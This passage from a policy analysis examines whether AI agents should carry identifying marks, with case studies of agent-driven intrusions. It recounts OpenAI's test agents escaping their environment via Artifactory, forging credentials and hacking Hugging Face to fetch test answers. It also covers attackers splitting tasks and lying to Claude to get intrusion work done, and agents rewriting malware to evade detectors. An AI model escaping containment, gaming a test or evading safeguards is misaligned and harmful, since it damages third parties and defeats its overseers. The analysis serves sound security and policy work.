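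Even if they had obeyed, the attack might not have carried a mark. A customer who rents a model through an API sends it text and gets text back. The rest of the agent runs wherever the customer chooses, and the requests to the victim come from there. OpenAI could sign every reply it sends to the customer, but the customer's software could discard the signature before acting on the reply. With a product like ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, OpenAI itself sends the requests to websites and can sign them.

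A watermark in the model's choices of action would be harder to discard, because the provider's code picks each word of the reply. An intrusion can also take thousands of steps, which gives a detector many choices to count. In the earlier example of an agent that picks marked options 65% of the time, an investigator needed about 350 choices to test 10 million logs against one key with little risk of a false match.

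Pairing two models weakens the evidence. Suppose one provider's model makes only half of the choices and the other half are unrelated to that provider's key. The share of marked options falls from 65% to 57.5%, and the score after *N* choices falls from 0.3√*N* to 0.15√*N*. The investigator needs four times as many choices, or about 1,400, which is still feasible in a long intrusion. But researchers have tested these watermarks on agents that choose from fixed lists of tools, whereas an intruder's agent writes its own commands, so nobody knows whether the 65% rate is realistic.

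If the watermark worked, the victim would learn which provider to ask. The provider's records would be far more useful than the mark, since they may contain the customer's payment details, internet addresses and every instruction given to the model. The name on the account may be stolen, as it very likely was for many of Fox Tempest's certificates, but the provider can close the account and keep the evidence. Only a few companies host the most capable closed models, so the police could also ask each of them, and the mark would mostly save time, as in the earlier example of scam calls.

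Providers may not notice an attack. In *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, examines a state-backed campaign whose operators divided an intrusion into thousands of small tasks that each looked like routine security work. It warns that attackers can also spread the work over several providers, so that each sees only a fragment.

An agent ID that stayed the same across providers would help them connect the fragments, unless the criminal opened each account under a different stolen name.

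### Criminals who run the model themselves

A criminal who runs an open-weight model doesn't need an account with any provider and can leave off signatures, IDs and most watermarks, whatever marks providers are required to add.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues treat sophisticated attacks of this kind as a future danger, and the incidents they describe mostly involve hosted models. This doesn't show that criminals avoid open models, because providers of hosted models keep logs and can publish what they find, while only the owner of a private machine has its logs. When Hugging Face first announced its breach, it could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one.

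The investigation of that breach also showed how capable open models have become. Hugging Face first tried hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Analysing an intrusion requires much of the knowledge needed to carry one out.

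Criminals can also divide an attack between open and hosted models. A hosted model might write a harmless-looking program that tests passwords, which an open model then uses against a bank. If the hosted model's output carried a mark, investigators could at best trace the program to the model's provider, whose logs would show a customer asking for an ordinary security tool. The evidence of the crime would be on the criminal's own machine. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that attackers are already spreading their work across models and systems in this way.

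Investigators would still have their usual clues, such as rented servers, payments, reused accounts and mistakes. Such clues led to OpenAI in the Hugging Face breach, although it helped greatly that OpenAI was also investigating.

### Agents that someone else takes over

In a 2025 attack known as s1ngularity, Mittelsteadt and colleagues report, the attackers hijacked their targets' agents and used them to manage data theft.

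If those agents had carried marks, the marks would have been genuine and would probably have survived the hijacking, as the claims agent's token did in the hospital example. Tracing the requests would have led to the victim.

A signature that identifies a hijacked agent's owner can be useful if the owner doesn't know about the attack. A storage service that noticed a signed agent uploading stolen passwords could warn the owner, who could shut the agent down and revoke its key. However, a hijacked agent may do much of its work on the owner's computer, searching files and preparing them for theft. No outside service sees those steps, so none would check the signature until the data began to leave.

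The law should not treat a valid mark as proof that the owner ordered the attack. A reasonable rule might presume that the operator is responsible but allow the operator to show that someone else took control of the agent. To show this, the operator would need a tamper-proof record of what the agent had read, including any malicious instructions. Operators would have a reason to keep such a record, because they would have trouble proving a hijacking without it.

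Compulsory marks could make hijacking more attractive. If banks and shops refuse unmarked agents, an attacker who hijacks a marked one gains access that an unmarked agent wouldn't have. The makers of Stuxnet used stolen certificates for a similar reason. A service that admits marked agents should therefore limit what each one can do.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the test. The agents' environment had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a package-storage program that OpenAI ran for them.

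According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents used Artifactory to leave messages for each other and eventually to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and went to get them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says, in a summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with such tests.

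The two companies' accounts show how long each of them lacked part of the picture:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were misusing Artifactory | OpenAI's responders linked the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had failed after heavy use by the agents | OpenAI found an administrator-level break-in, shut Artifactory down and revoked the agents' credentials |
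| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, and agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory | OpenAI's report mentions no new alert until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion but didn't know whose agents they were |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | It had told law enforcement and still didn't know which model was involved |
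| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | OpenAI was asking, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies compared their evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public learned who had run the agents |

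### How the companies made the connection

The agents had stored stolen material in an account on an outside service. When OpenAI's staff examined the files on 20 July, they found login credentials for Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the breach. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

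Hugging Face's investigation had found two more matching clues, the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The server's name helped identify the agent, although nobody had put it there for that purpose.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to its later technical report, the team had found suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems but needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect it to the breach.

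This tracing depended on two companies that both wanted the answer and were willing to share evidence. The operator telephoned the victim, which a criminal would not have done. OpenAI expects criminals to use similar groups of agents deliberately in the near future, and their victims will have to trace the agents without the operator's help.

### Whether an identifier would have shortened it

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on or about 13 July, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. If Hugging Face had found a readable agent ID in its logs on the first day, it could have called OpenAI up to a week earlier.

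That week might have prevented the agents' further break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, though it would not have undone the damage at Hugging Face, where the intrusion was already over. It could also have allowed earlier warnings to others, since the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI was still contacting service owners on 28 July.

The agents probably wouldn't have carried an ID. OpenAI didn't intend them to reach the internet, so it had little reason to equip them to sign requests to outside websites. A law that applies only when a company releases a product might also miss the model that did most of the damage, an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A marking duty would have to include agents in training and testing to cover such cases.

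A signature on each request would also have been hard to preserve. The agents sent many requests through other people's systems, including a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. Such a system sends its own request, without the agent's signature. The agents also logged in with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, so Hugging Face's records would have linked the activity to those users, who had nothing to do with the attack.

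OpenAI could have had its network sign outgoing requests instead of relying on the agents to sign them. If the network had signed everything that left Artifactory, some of the early requests to Hugging Face might have carried OpenAI's name even though the agents had escaped. But the agents gained control of Artifactory in June and again in July. They also obtained the key that it used to sign administrator credentials, and forged credentials that it accepted. Any signing key for outgoing requests would therefore have had to be on a separate system that the agents couldn't reach.

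A watermark in the agents' choices might have lasted longer. Schneier quotes Hugging Face as saying it recovered about 17,600 actions, mostly from logs the agents left on the outside machine. Even if only one in ten was a real choice between alternatives, 1,760 would remain, about five times the 350 needed in the earlier example. A laboratory that held OpenAI's watermark key could have tested the log before anyone at OpenAI suspected a connection. This assumes that OpenAI watermarks its research prototypes and that the method works on an intruder's commands, but neither is established.

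OpenAI's responders linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but let the test continue, so identifying the agents was not the main problem inside the company. Separate IDs could have helped the responders see how many agents were involved, because many of them shared one Artifactory credential. Someone would still have had to recognise the danger and stop the test. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even a perfect agent ID would have reached Hugging Face only after the attack had begun.

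Knowing the operator's name also doesn't settle what should happen next. Schneier asks why the US authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the anti-hacking law, and suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The law punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without permission, and OpenAI says that its agents' actions were unintended. A prosecutor would have to prove intent even if the agents were clearly marked. If lawmakers want marks to lead to compensation for victims, they will need a rule that makes operators liable for agents they fail to contain.

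### Whether a mandate burdens only the law-abiding

The obvious objection to compulsory marks is that honest operators will pay for them while criminals leave them off. Supporters can reply that much misuse goes through companies that would comply.

The objection is correct that criminals who run their own models would ignore the requirement, while a student or small business running the same model would have to register, manage keys and worry about fines. Hijacking is nearly as big a problem for supporters of the requirement, because an honest owner who had paid to mark an agent would become the first suspect if someone hijacked it.

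A mandate would remove much of the advantage companies gain by hiding, as long as the penalty exceeded the profit. Perplexity, for example, is a well-known company that courts can reach. In Cloudflare's test, OpenAI bore the burden because identification was voluntary.

The Mexican campaign supports the reply, since both model families involved came from companies that a law could bind. But nobody has published how much criminal use passes through such companies, and the known cases probably overstate it because providers keep records. The campaign also doesn't show that providers need to mark anything. Checking who their customers are, keeping logs and answering the police quickly would give investigators most of the same help.

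The Hugging Face breach suggests that law-abiding companies' agents can also cause harm. The agents belonged to OpenAI, one of the companies most likely to comply with a marking law. A duty that bound only such companies would have covered the agents if it included internal testing. OpenAI also has far more money and staff to meet such a duty than a student with a home-made agent.

However, Hugging Face's experience as a victim is a warning about careless rules. Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable refused much of its defensive work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, and Hugging Face had to rely on an open-weight model that it ran itself. If other services had refused to deal with any unmarked agent, its defensive agents might have had trouble getting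 outside help during the emergency.

These cases are a reason to put the heaviest duties on companies that host agents for others or test powerful models, because their failures can do great harm. People who run their own agents could have a lighter duty that covers only risky actions, such as making payments.

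## States that will not mark their agents

A government can fine a company that leaves its AI agents unmarked, but it is very unlikely to fine its own intelligence services and has little power over another country's. These services have good reasons to leave marks off, and many laws allow them to.

### Why a state would leave the mark off

Spies often need to stay inside a network for months. If their AI agents carried a mark the victim could read, the victim's security staff could search the logs for it, remove the agents and fix the flaw that let them in. Other targets could then search for the same mark.

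A state that truthfully marked its agents would also be admitting to any attack they carried out. Governments rarely admit to breaking into each other's computers, and the victim can usually identify only a probable culprit. To some extent this doubt suits both sides, because the attacker can deny everything and the victim's government can respond mildly without seeming to tolerate an open attack. A valid signature from the attacking state would make both harder.

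A state that wants to intimidate a rival through sabotage has more reason to take credit. Its threat to shut down a power grid would be more believable if it could prove that its agents were already inside. But the proof would help the rival find and remove them. The state can avoid this risk by waiting until after the attack to claim responsibility.

Democracies have the same incentives. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending and disrupting networks, according to *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The article argues that agents would relieve the shortage of skilled hackers that limits cyber operations. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian networks, for example, became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion. A state with capable agents could attack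 many more targets at once, but if it marked the agents, it would have to answer for every attack.

### What the law exempts

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation supplies or uses them. A contractor that builds an agent solely for an intelligence service therefore has no duty under Article 50 to mark what the agent produces.

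The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells the same agent to banks and to a defence ministry, the version for banks must still meet the Act's requirements, but the ministry could ask for an unmarked copy.

Other laws make similar exceptions. The Council of Europe's convention on AI does not cover national defence, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. The US anti-hacking law, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity, exempts lawfully authorised work by American intelligence agencies. Warships don't have to carry AIS transponders, and the plastic explosives convention gave armed forces longer than civilians to dispose of unmarked stocks.

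These exemptions make little difference to foreign spies, who would ignore the law anyway. They matter more for a state's own agencies and contractors, whose agents can escape or attack the wrong target. A law could exempt an agency from marking its agents but still require it to keep a secret record of each agent it releases and how to stop it. IAPS researchers writing in Just Security want senior officials to review a written risk assessment before authorising high-risk operations, and the record could go in the same file. The record would not help a victim directly, but if an agent escaped, as OpenAI's did, the agency could recognise it.

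### A Chinese campaign on an American model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded.

The attackers chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework split each intrusion into small technical tasks, which looked harmless on their own, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The attackers also told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes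 reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic says humans had to step in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was as successful or autonomous as Anthropic reported. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* describes the campaign's impact as unknown and notes that such an operation exploits existing weaknesses, such as default passwords and missing updates. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work. For a marking rule, however, how the campaign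 was discovered matters more than exactly how autonomous it was.

Anthropic noticed the activity by monitoring how customers used Claude, and did not rely on any mark to detect it or respond to it. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

A mark would probably have added little. The attackers ran their own tools, so at best a watermark in Claude's choices would have led a victim to Anthropic, not to China. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but does not explain in its report what evidence links the accounts to the Chinese state, so outsiders cannot check the most important conclusion.

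The group gave a foreign company a record of its work by using that company's model. It presumably accepted the risk because Claude was more capable or more convenient than a model it could run itself. Publicity did not deter every state from using hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data.

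More careful states may never appear in such reports. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring.

Providers may also be less likely to expose their own governments. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes how the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude in February 2026. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance, and the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. A government that can put this much pressure on a provider over its terms of use could probably also influence what the provider publishes about the government's operations.

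### Malware that asks a model for commands

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used a language model while it was running. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) calls the program LAMEHUG. It worked as follows:

1. Government staff received an email that appeared to come from a ministry official, with LAMEHUG hidden in the attachment.
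2. When someone opened the attachment, the program sent a language model written descriptions of what it needed to do.
3. The model replied with Windows commands, and the program ran them.
4. The commands collected information about the computer and searched its folders for documents, which the program sent to the attackers.

CERT-UA links the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. The attackers sent the emails from a hacked account and ran the operation through hacked servers, so tracing the emails or the servers led first to other victims.

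According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, the LAMEHUG malware used the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* identifies it as an open-source model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A watermark in the commands could therefore have led investigators to Alibaba, and a signature on the model's replies to Hugging Face, its American host, although neither company had ordered the attack and the suspected attackers were Russian.

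Google, which calls the LAMEHUG malware PROMPTSTEAL, says this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in a live operation. LAMEHUG did much less planning than the agents in the GTG-1002 campaign, so a marking law with a narrow definition of an agent might not cover it.

LAMEHUG still depended on a host, which could refuse its requests or look for the account behind them. In Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google's Billy Leonard worries that hackers who download open models may be able to weaken the models' safeguards.

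### How investigators identify a state

Investigators usually have no mark or provider's records to help them identify the state behind an attack. They look for servers, internet domains and pieces of code from earlier attacks. They also consider the attackers' language, working hours and choice of targets. Intelligence agencies may also have informants or intercepted messages, but they often can't publish this evidence without losing the source.

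A single clue rarely settles the matter. Suppose a clue appears in 90% of one group's operations and 30% of everyone else's. Finding it multiplies the odds that the group is responsible:

new odds = old odds × 0.9 / 0.3.

If the investigators start with a 10% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 9, three independent clues of this strength multiply the odds by 27. The new odds are 3 to 1, which is a 75% probability.

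Agents could make such clues much easier to fake. A human team that wanted to pass for North Korean hackers would need to write convincing Korean and work unfamiliar hours for months. An agent could do both on instruction, though the group's deeper technical habits might be harder to copy. If imitation made each clue appear in 60% of everyone else's operations, the same three clues would raise a 10% suspicion to only 27%. They would be even weaker evidence if one instruction had planted all three, because they would no longer be independent.

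Code is also becoming a weaker clue. GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source tools that anyone can download. GTG-20006 had its own malware, but its agents watched for detection by security products and rewrote the malware until those products no longer detected it. An investigator who had learned to recognise one version might not recognise the next.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators have long treated sophisticated attacks as a sign of state involvement. Anthropic now considers this sign unreliable, because individuals using agents have run campaigns that until recently required a skilled team.

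One of Anthropic's cases shows how hard it can be to tell a state operation from a private one. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown software flaws in one month. It also collected material that matched the interests of Chinese state intelligence. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. Anthropic does not say that a government directed them, and even with this much detail about the members, it could not, or did not, establish whom they were working for.

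Csernatoni and Pawlak expect agents to make attribution more complex and more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals, though they think existing methods can still work. They mention proposals for cryptographic agent identities and records of agents' actions. Such identities and records could help investigators rule out many legitimate agents, but a state that wanted to stay hidden would not give its agents a true identity.

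Agents can also leave more evidence than human hackers do. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude kept written records of the systems it had found, the passwords it had stolen and the progress of each attack. Anyone who seized those files would have had an unusually complete account of the operation. But agents may leave fewer of the usual traces from rented servers and payments if they learn to obtain their own servers and money.

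### When one state uses another's identity

States planted false clues before they had AI agents. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, Russian military hackers attacked the organisers' computers with malware that resembled North Korean code. Kaspersky researchers exposed the imitation when they noticed that a hidden part of the file did not match the tools used to build the rest.

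A stolen signing key leaves no such mismatch. If country A stole a key from a government laboratory in country B and used it to sign an agent's requests to a power company in country C, the signatures would be valid, as were those made with Stuxnet's stolen certificates.

Criminals already use other people's AI accounts to hide their identity. Anthropic reports that stolen API keys give attackers "cover", because the provider attributes their activity to the keys' rightful owners. One hacktivist used stolen keys to run a campaign for a month, mixing the requests with the owners' ordinary traffic. A state could do the same with keys stolen from a company in a rival country, and the provider's records would then point to the wrong government.

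Compulsory marks could make this kind of deception more effective. If country C trusted signatures, it might retaliate against B before anyone discovered the theft. The IAPS researchers warn that governments could mistake a cyber operation for an attack on nuclear command systems, and that the speed of agents would leave less time to correct the mistake. A forged identity would add to that danger.

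If someone stole Country B's signing key and used it in an attack, B could revoke the key and deny responsibility, but it couldn't prove that nobody in its government had ordered the attack. If B had ordered it, B could issue the same denial. A court can settle such a dispute with a company by ordering it to open its records, but no court can readily compel an intelligence service to do so. A government should therefore require separate evidence before it retaliates for an attack that carries another state's valid signature.

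### Agents inside a government's own networks

Governments want to identify the AI agents on their own networks. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, said the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across those agencies. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) describes what the agencies need as a digital birth certificate for each agent.

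The agencies' security policy, called Zero Trust, requires every user and device to prove its identity, even inside the network, and gives each as little access as possible. Cossa said this conflicts with how agents work, because an agent needs broad access to complete a task independently. He wants a common identity system first, with detailed rules on which data each agent can reach. His office planned to begin testing tools in operational settings in the autumn.

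Such a system has a good chance of working because the government is both the operator and the potential victim. It controls the checks and can refuse any agent that lacks a certificate. China's plans for digital identities also concern agents inside the country.

Governments also have a reason to mark agents that deal with the public. If a tax authority signed its agents' messages, fraudsters would find it harder to impersonate those agents. A government could do this and still not mark the agents it sends into another country's networks.

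### The Red Cross digital emblem

A state may also accept a mark that protects whoever carries it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been developing a digital version of the emblem that identifies hospitals and ambulances in war. In a design by researchers at ETH Zurich, a hospital could use it like this:

1. The hospital signs a statement that lists the internet addresses of its protected computers.
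2. A government or another recognised authority signs the hospital's key to confirm that the hospital is entitled to the emblem.
3. The hospital publishes the signed statements where other computers can easily find them, for example in the domain name system, which works as the internet's address book.
4. A military hacker's software reads the statements, verifies the signatures and leaves the hospital's computers alone.

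Military hackers must be able to check for the emblem without revealing an interest in the hospital. Otherwise, checking could give away a planned operation, and they would avoid it. The design therefore uses ordinary internet traffic for the check.

International humanitarian law already protects hospitals, and the emblem only makes that protection visible. Displaying it benefits both the hospital and any army that wants to obey the law. A mark on a spy's agent would not benefit both sides in this way. Even for hospitals, the emblem can't stop an attacker who ignores the law, and it could help ransomware gangs find targets. An army might also put the emblem on a military server, although humanitarian law prohibits such misuse.

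An aid organisation could mark an agent that manages medical supplies with the emblem. More importantly, governments could require their own military agents to check for the emblem before they damage a system. A state could accept this duty and keep its deniability, because it would not have to identify its agents. Other countries would still find it hard to prove which state had broken the rule, but they could see that someone had attacked a protected system.

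### Whether a treaty could be verified

Countries have agreed to mark weapons before. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia gave each long-range missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier. Inspectors could visit a base and compare the identifiers with the records the two countries had exchanged. These inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, but the method had worked for years. Missiles are large and expensive, and satellites can help count their launchers.

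An agent is easy to hide and copy, so a country could show inspectors one marked copy and keep thousands of unmarked ones elsewhere. The country would also be reluctant to show them the agent's code, because the code might reveal software flaws that the country planned to exploit. The other side could then fix those flaws or exploit them itself.

Attestation could let inspectors check a hash of the software on a server without reading the code. But they would have to know the server existed. A country that wanted to cheat could run its unmarked agents on a machine it had not declared, or rent one abroad.

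A more modest agreement could use a mark that only its owner can explain. Before releasing an agent, a state would choose a secret random number *r* and compute

*c* = H(country, *h*, *r*),

where *h* is a hash of the agent's code without the mark. The agent would carry *c*, which would look like random data to anyone else. If the agent spread beyond its target, the state could reveal *r* to the victim. The victim could then recompute *c*, confirm that the state had made the mark, and have more reason to trust its instructions for stopping the agent. As with the pseudonyms for users, the secret number stops anyone from finding the answer by trying every name. A fresh number for each copy would also prevent victims from searching their logs for a single repeated value.

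A state's mark would help only when the state wanted to admit responsibility, for example to prevent an accident from becoming a war. It would not identify a state that kept silent. It would also fail for an agent that rewrote its own code, as GTG-20006's malware did with the help of agents, unless the state made a new mark for each version.

A treaty could instead restrict what agents do, whoever runs them. The article in Just Security argues that a complete ban on highly autonomous hacking agents is unlikely to succeed, because states have too much to gain from them and earlier attempts at cyber arms control have made little progress. It proposes that states promise not to use them against nuclear command systems, and affirm that existing norms against attacking civilian targets and critical infrastructure apply to agents too. A victim's logs could show that someone had broken such a promise,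 but investigators would still have to identify the state from the usual clues.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The reported commitments do not include marking governments' agents or a procedure for deciding who was behind an attack.

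Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes that the compact cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The list does not include identifying states' agents or verifying what they do. The disclosure rules could still apply when a government loses control of an agent, unless the final text exempts national security, as the AI Act does.

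## What to do about agents that carry no mark

A regulator may never find the operator of an unmarked agent. But the bank, hospital or shop that the agent tries to use can refuse it, slow it down or watch it closely without knowing who sent it.

An airline could refuse unmarked agents by rejecting every request to its booking API that lacks a valid signature. This would keep out attackers who have no mark, but also honest operators who don't have one yet. When it rejects a request, the airline should explain what is missing so that an operator whose key has expired can fix the problem.

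Slowing unmarked agents down is less drastic than blocking them. A limit of ten requests a minute would hardly affect someone comparing a few flights, but an attacker trying a million stolen passwords would need about 70 days. If the limit applies to each internet address separately, though, an attacker with 1,000 addresses would finish in under two hours. A single limit on all unmarked requests would prevent this, but the attacker could then use up the allowance and shut out honest visitors.

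Watching means keeping fuller logs of unmarked agents and having security staff examine anything odd. It inconveniences honest visitors least, but it takes staff time, which is scarce. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed.

### Starting with banks and hospitals

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that operators of critical infrastructure require an agent ID from every outside agent that deals with them, starting with finance and health care. The duty would fall on the bank or hospital, which a regulator can easily find and inspect. Governments could mandate these ID checks, fund them through grants and tax credits, or do both, since many operators would struggle to afford the new software and logging.

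They chose these sectors partly because agents are already starting to make payments there and will soon handle insurance claims. Attacks on these sectors also do great harm. More than half of ransomware attacks in 2025 were on critical infrastructure, and a 2026 study associated ransomware attacks on hospitals with a 34–38% rise in patient deaths.

Banks and hospitals are also large enough customers to influence the companies that supply agents. If every insurer demanded IDs, a company selling claims agents would have to issue them. Regulators could build on existing rules, too. American health-care systems must already give each user a unique name or number, and banks must check who their customers are to prevent money laundering. A regulator could extend the banks' duty to include checking who is responsible for an agent.

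Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who run their own models will mostly carry no ID, and that others can steal IDs, keep changing them or work through an ordinary browser. They therefore suggest closer logging and tighter rate limits for traffic without an ID. A sudden change in the ratio of marked to unmarked traffic could also signal a large automated attack.

They expect benefits even if only "a plurality" of agents carry IDs. This is plausible for tracing a hijacked agent, because its ID is useful however many other agents have one. But a missing ID reveals very little until nearly all honest agents carry one.

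### How much a missing mark reveals

Take a service that receives a million requests from agents, of which 10,000 are malicious and carry no mark. If *c* is the share of honest requests that carry a mark, the malicious share of unmarked requests is

10,000 / (10,000 + 990,000 × (1 − *c*)).

| Traffic | Honest requests without a mark | Malicious share of unmarked requests | Honest requests refused for each malicious one |
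|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only, 10% of honest requests marked | 891,000 | 1.1% | 89 |
| Agents only, 50% marked | 495,000 | 2.0% | 50 |
| Agents only, 95% marked | 49,500 | 16.8% | 5 |
| 95% marked, plus a million human requests | 1,049,500 | 0.9% | 105 |

Without looking at marks, the service would know that 1% of agent requests were malicious. When only 10% of honest requests carry marks, a missing mark hardly changes that estimate. When 95% do, a security team that examines 1,000 unmarked requests will find about 168 malicious ones, compared with about ten in a random sample of 1,000 from all agent requests.

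Even then, five out of six unmarked requests are honest. Malicious requests would make up half of the unmarked ones only if about 99% of honest requests carried marks.

Whether a service should refuse unmarked agents therefore depends on how much harm an attack could do. A hospital might reasonably turn away five honest agents to keep one attacker out of its medication system, but a newspaper would gain little from the same rule. A service could also monitor unmarked agents at first and announce a date when it will start refusing them. Honest operators would then have a reason to get marks before the deadline, and fewer of them would be refused.

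### Channels that people share

People's requests carry no mark, so adding a million of them reduces the malicious share of unmarked requests from 16.8% to 0.9%. Getting more agents to carry marks would barely help, because the 10,000 malicious requests would still make up only 1% of the unmarked total even if every honest agent had one.

A service can therefore require marks on its API but not on its ordinary web page, so an attacker refused by the API can try the page instead. The service can partly prevent this by removing from the page anything that only software needs. An insurer, for instance, could let people look up one claim at a time on its website and allow bulk downloads only through the API.

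### When attackers have valid marks

The calculation so far assumes that no attacker has a mark. If a share *a* of malicious requests carry valid ones, a missing mark multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by

(1 − *a*) / (1 − *c*).

If 95% of honest requests are marked and no malicious ones are (*a* = 0), the odds that a request is malicious rise twentyfold when it has no mark, from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 5. If attackers steal or register enough marks to cover half of their requests, the malicious share of unmarked requests on the API falls from 16.8% to 9.2%. If they cover 90%, the share falls to 2.0%, and refusing unmarked requests stops only 1,000 of the 10,000 malicious ones. If they cover 95%, honest and malicious requests are equally likely to be unmarked, so a missing mark doesn't help distinguish them.

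A valid mark also becomes less reassuring. When attackers put valid marks on 90% of their requests, 0.95% of marked requests are malicious, barely less than the 1% for all requests. A bank that had relaxed its other checks for marked agents could then be worse off than if it had ignored marks.

### Fingerprints of coding agents

A service that can't rely on marks may still be able to recognise an agent by patterns in its behaviour. GitHub, a code-sharing site, is a good place to test this because many coding agents sign their work there, which gives researchers labelled examples.

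In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) used 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) to train software to identify which of five agents wrote each one. The software achieved an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that combines precision (the share of identifications that are correct) and recall (the share of cases found). The score is weaker evidence than it seems that the software can catch unmarked agents, because the test included no human work and the software recognised only 57% of the pull requests by Claude Code, the agent with the fewest examples.

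Ghaleb's *AgenTag* (2026) added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. On equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, the software separated the two with an F1 of 0.89. It relied on how the agents described their changes, and the code contributed little. Removing product names, links and standard templates hardly reduced its ability to tell the agents apart, so it wasn't relying only on labels the agents had left.

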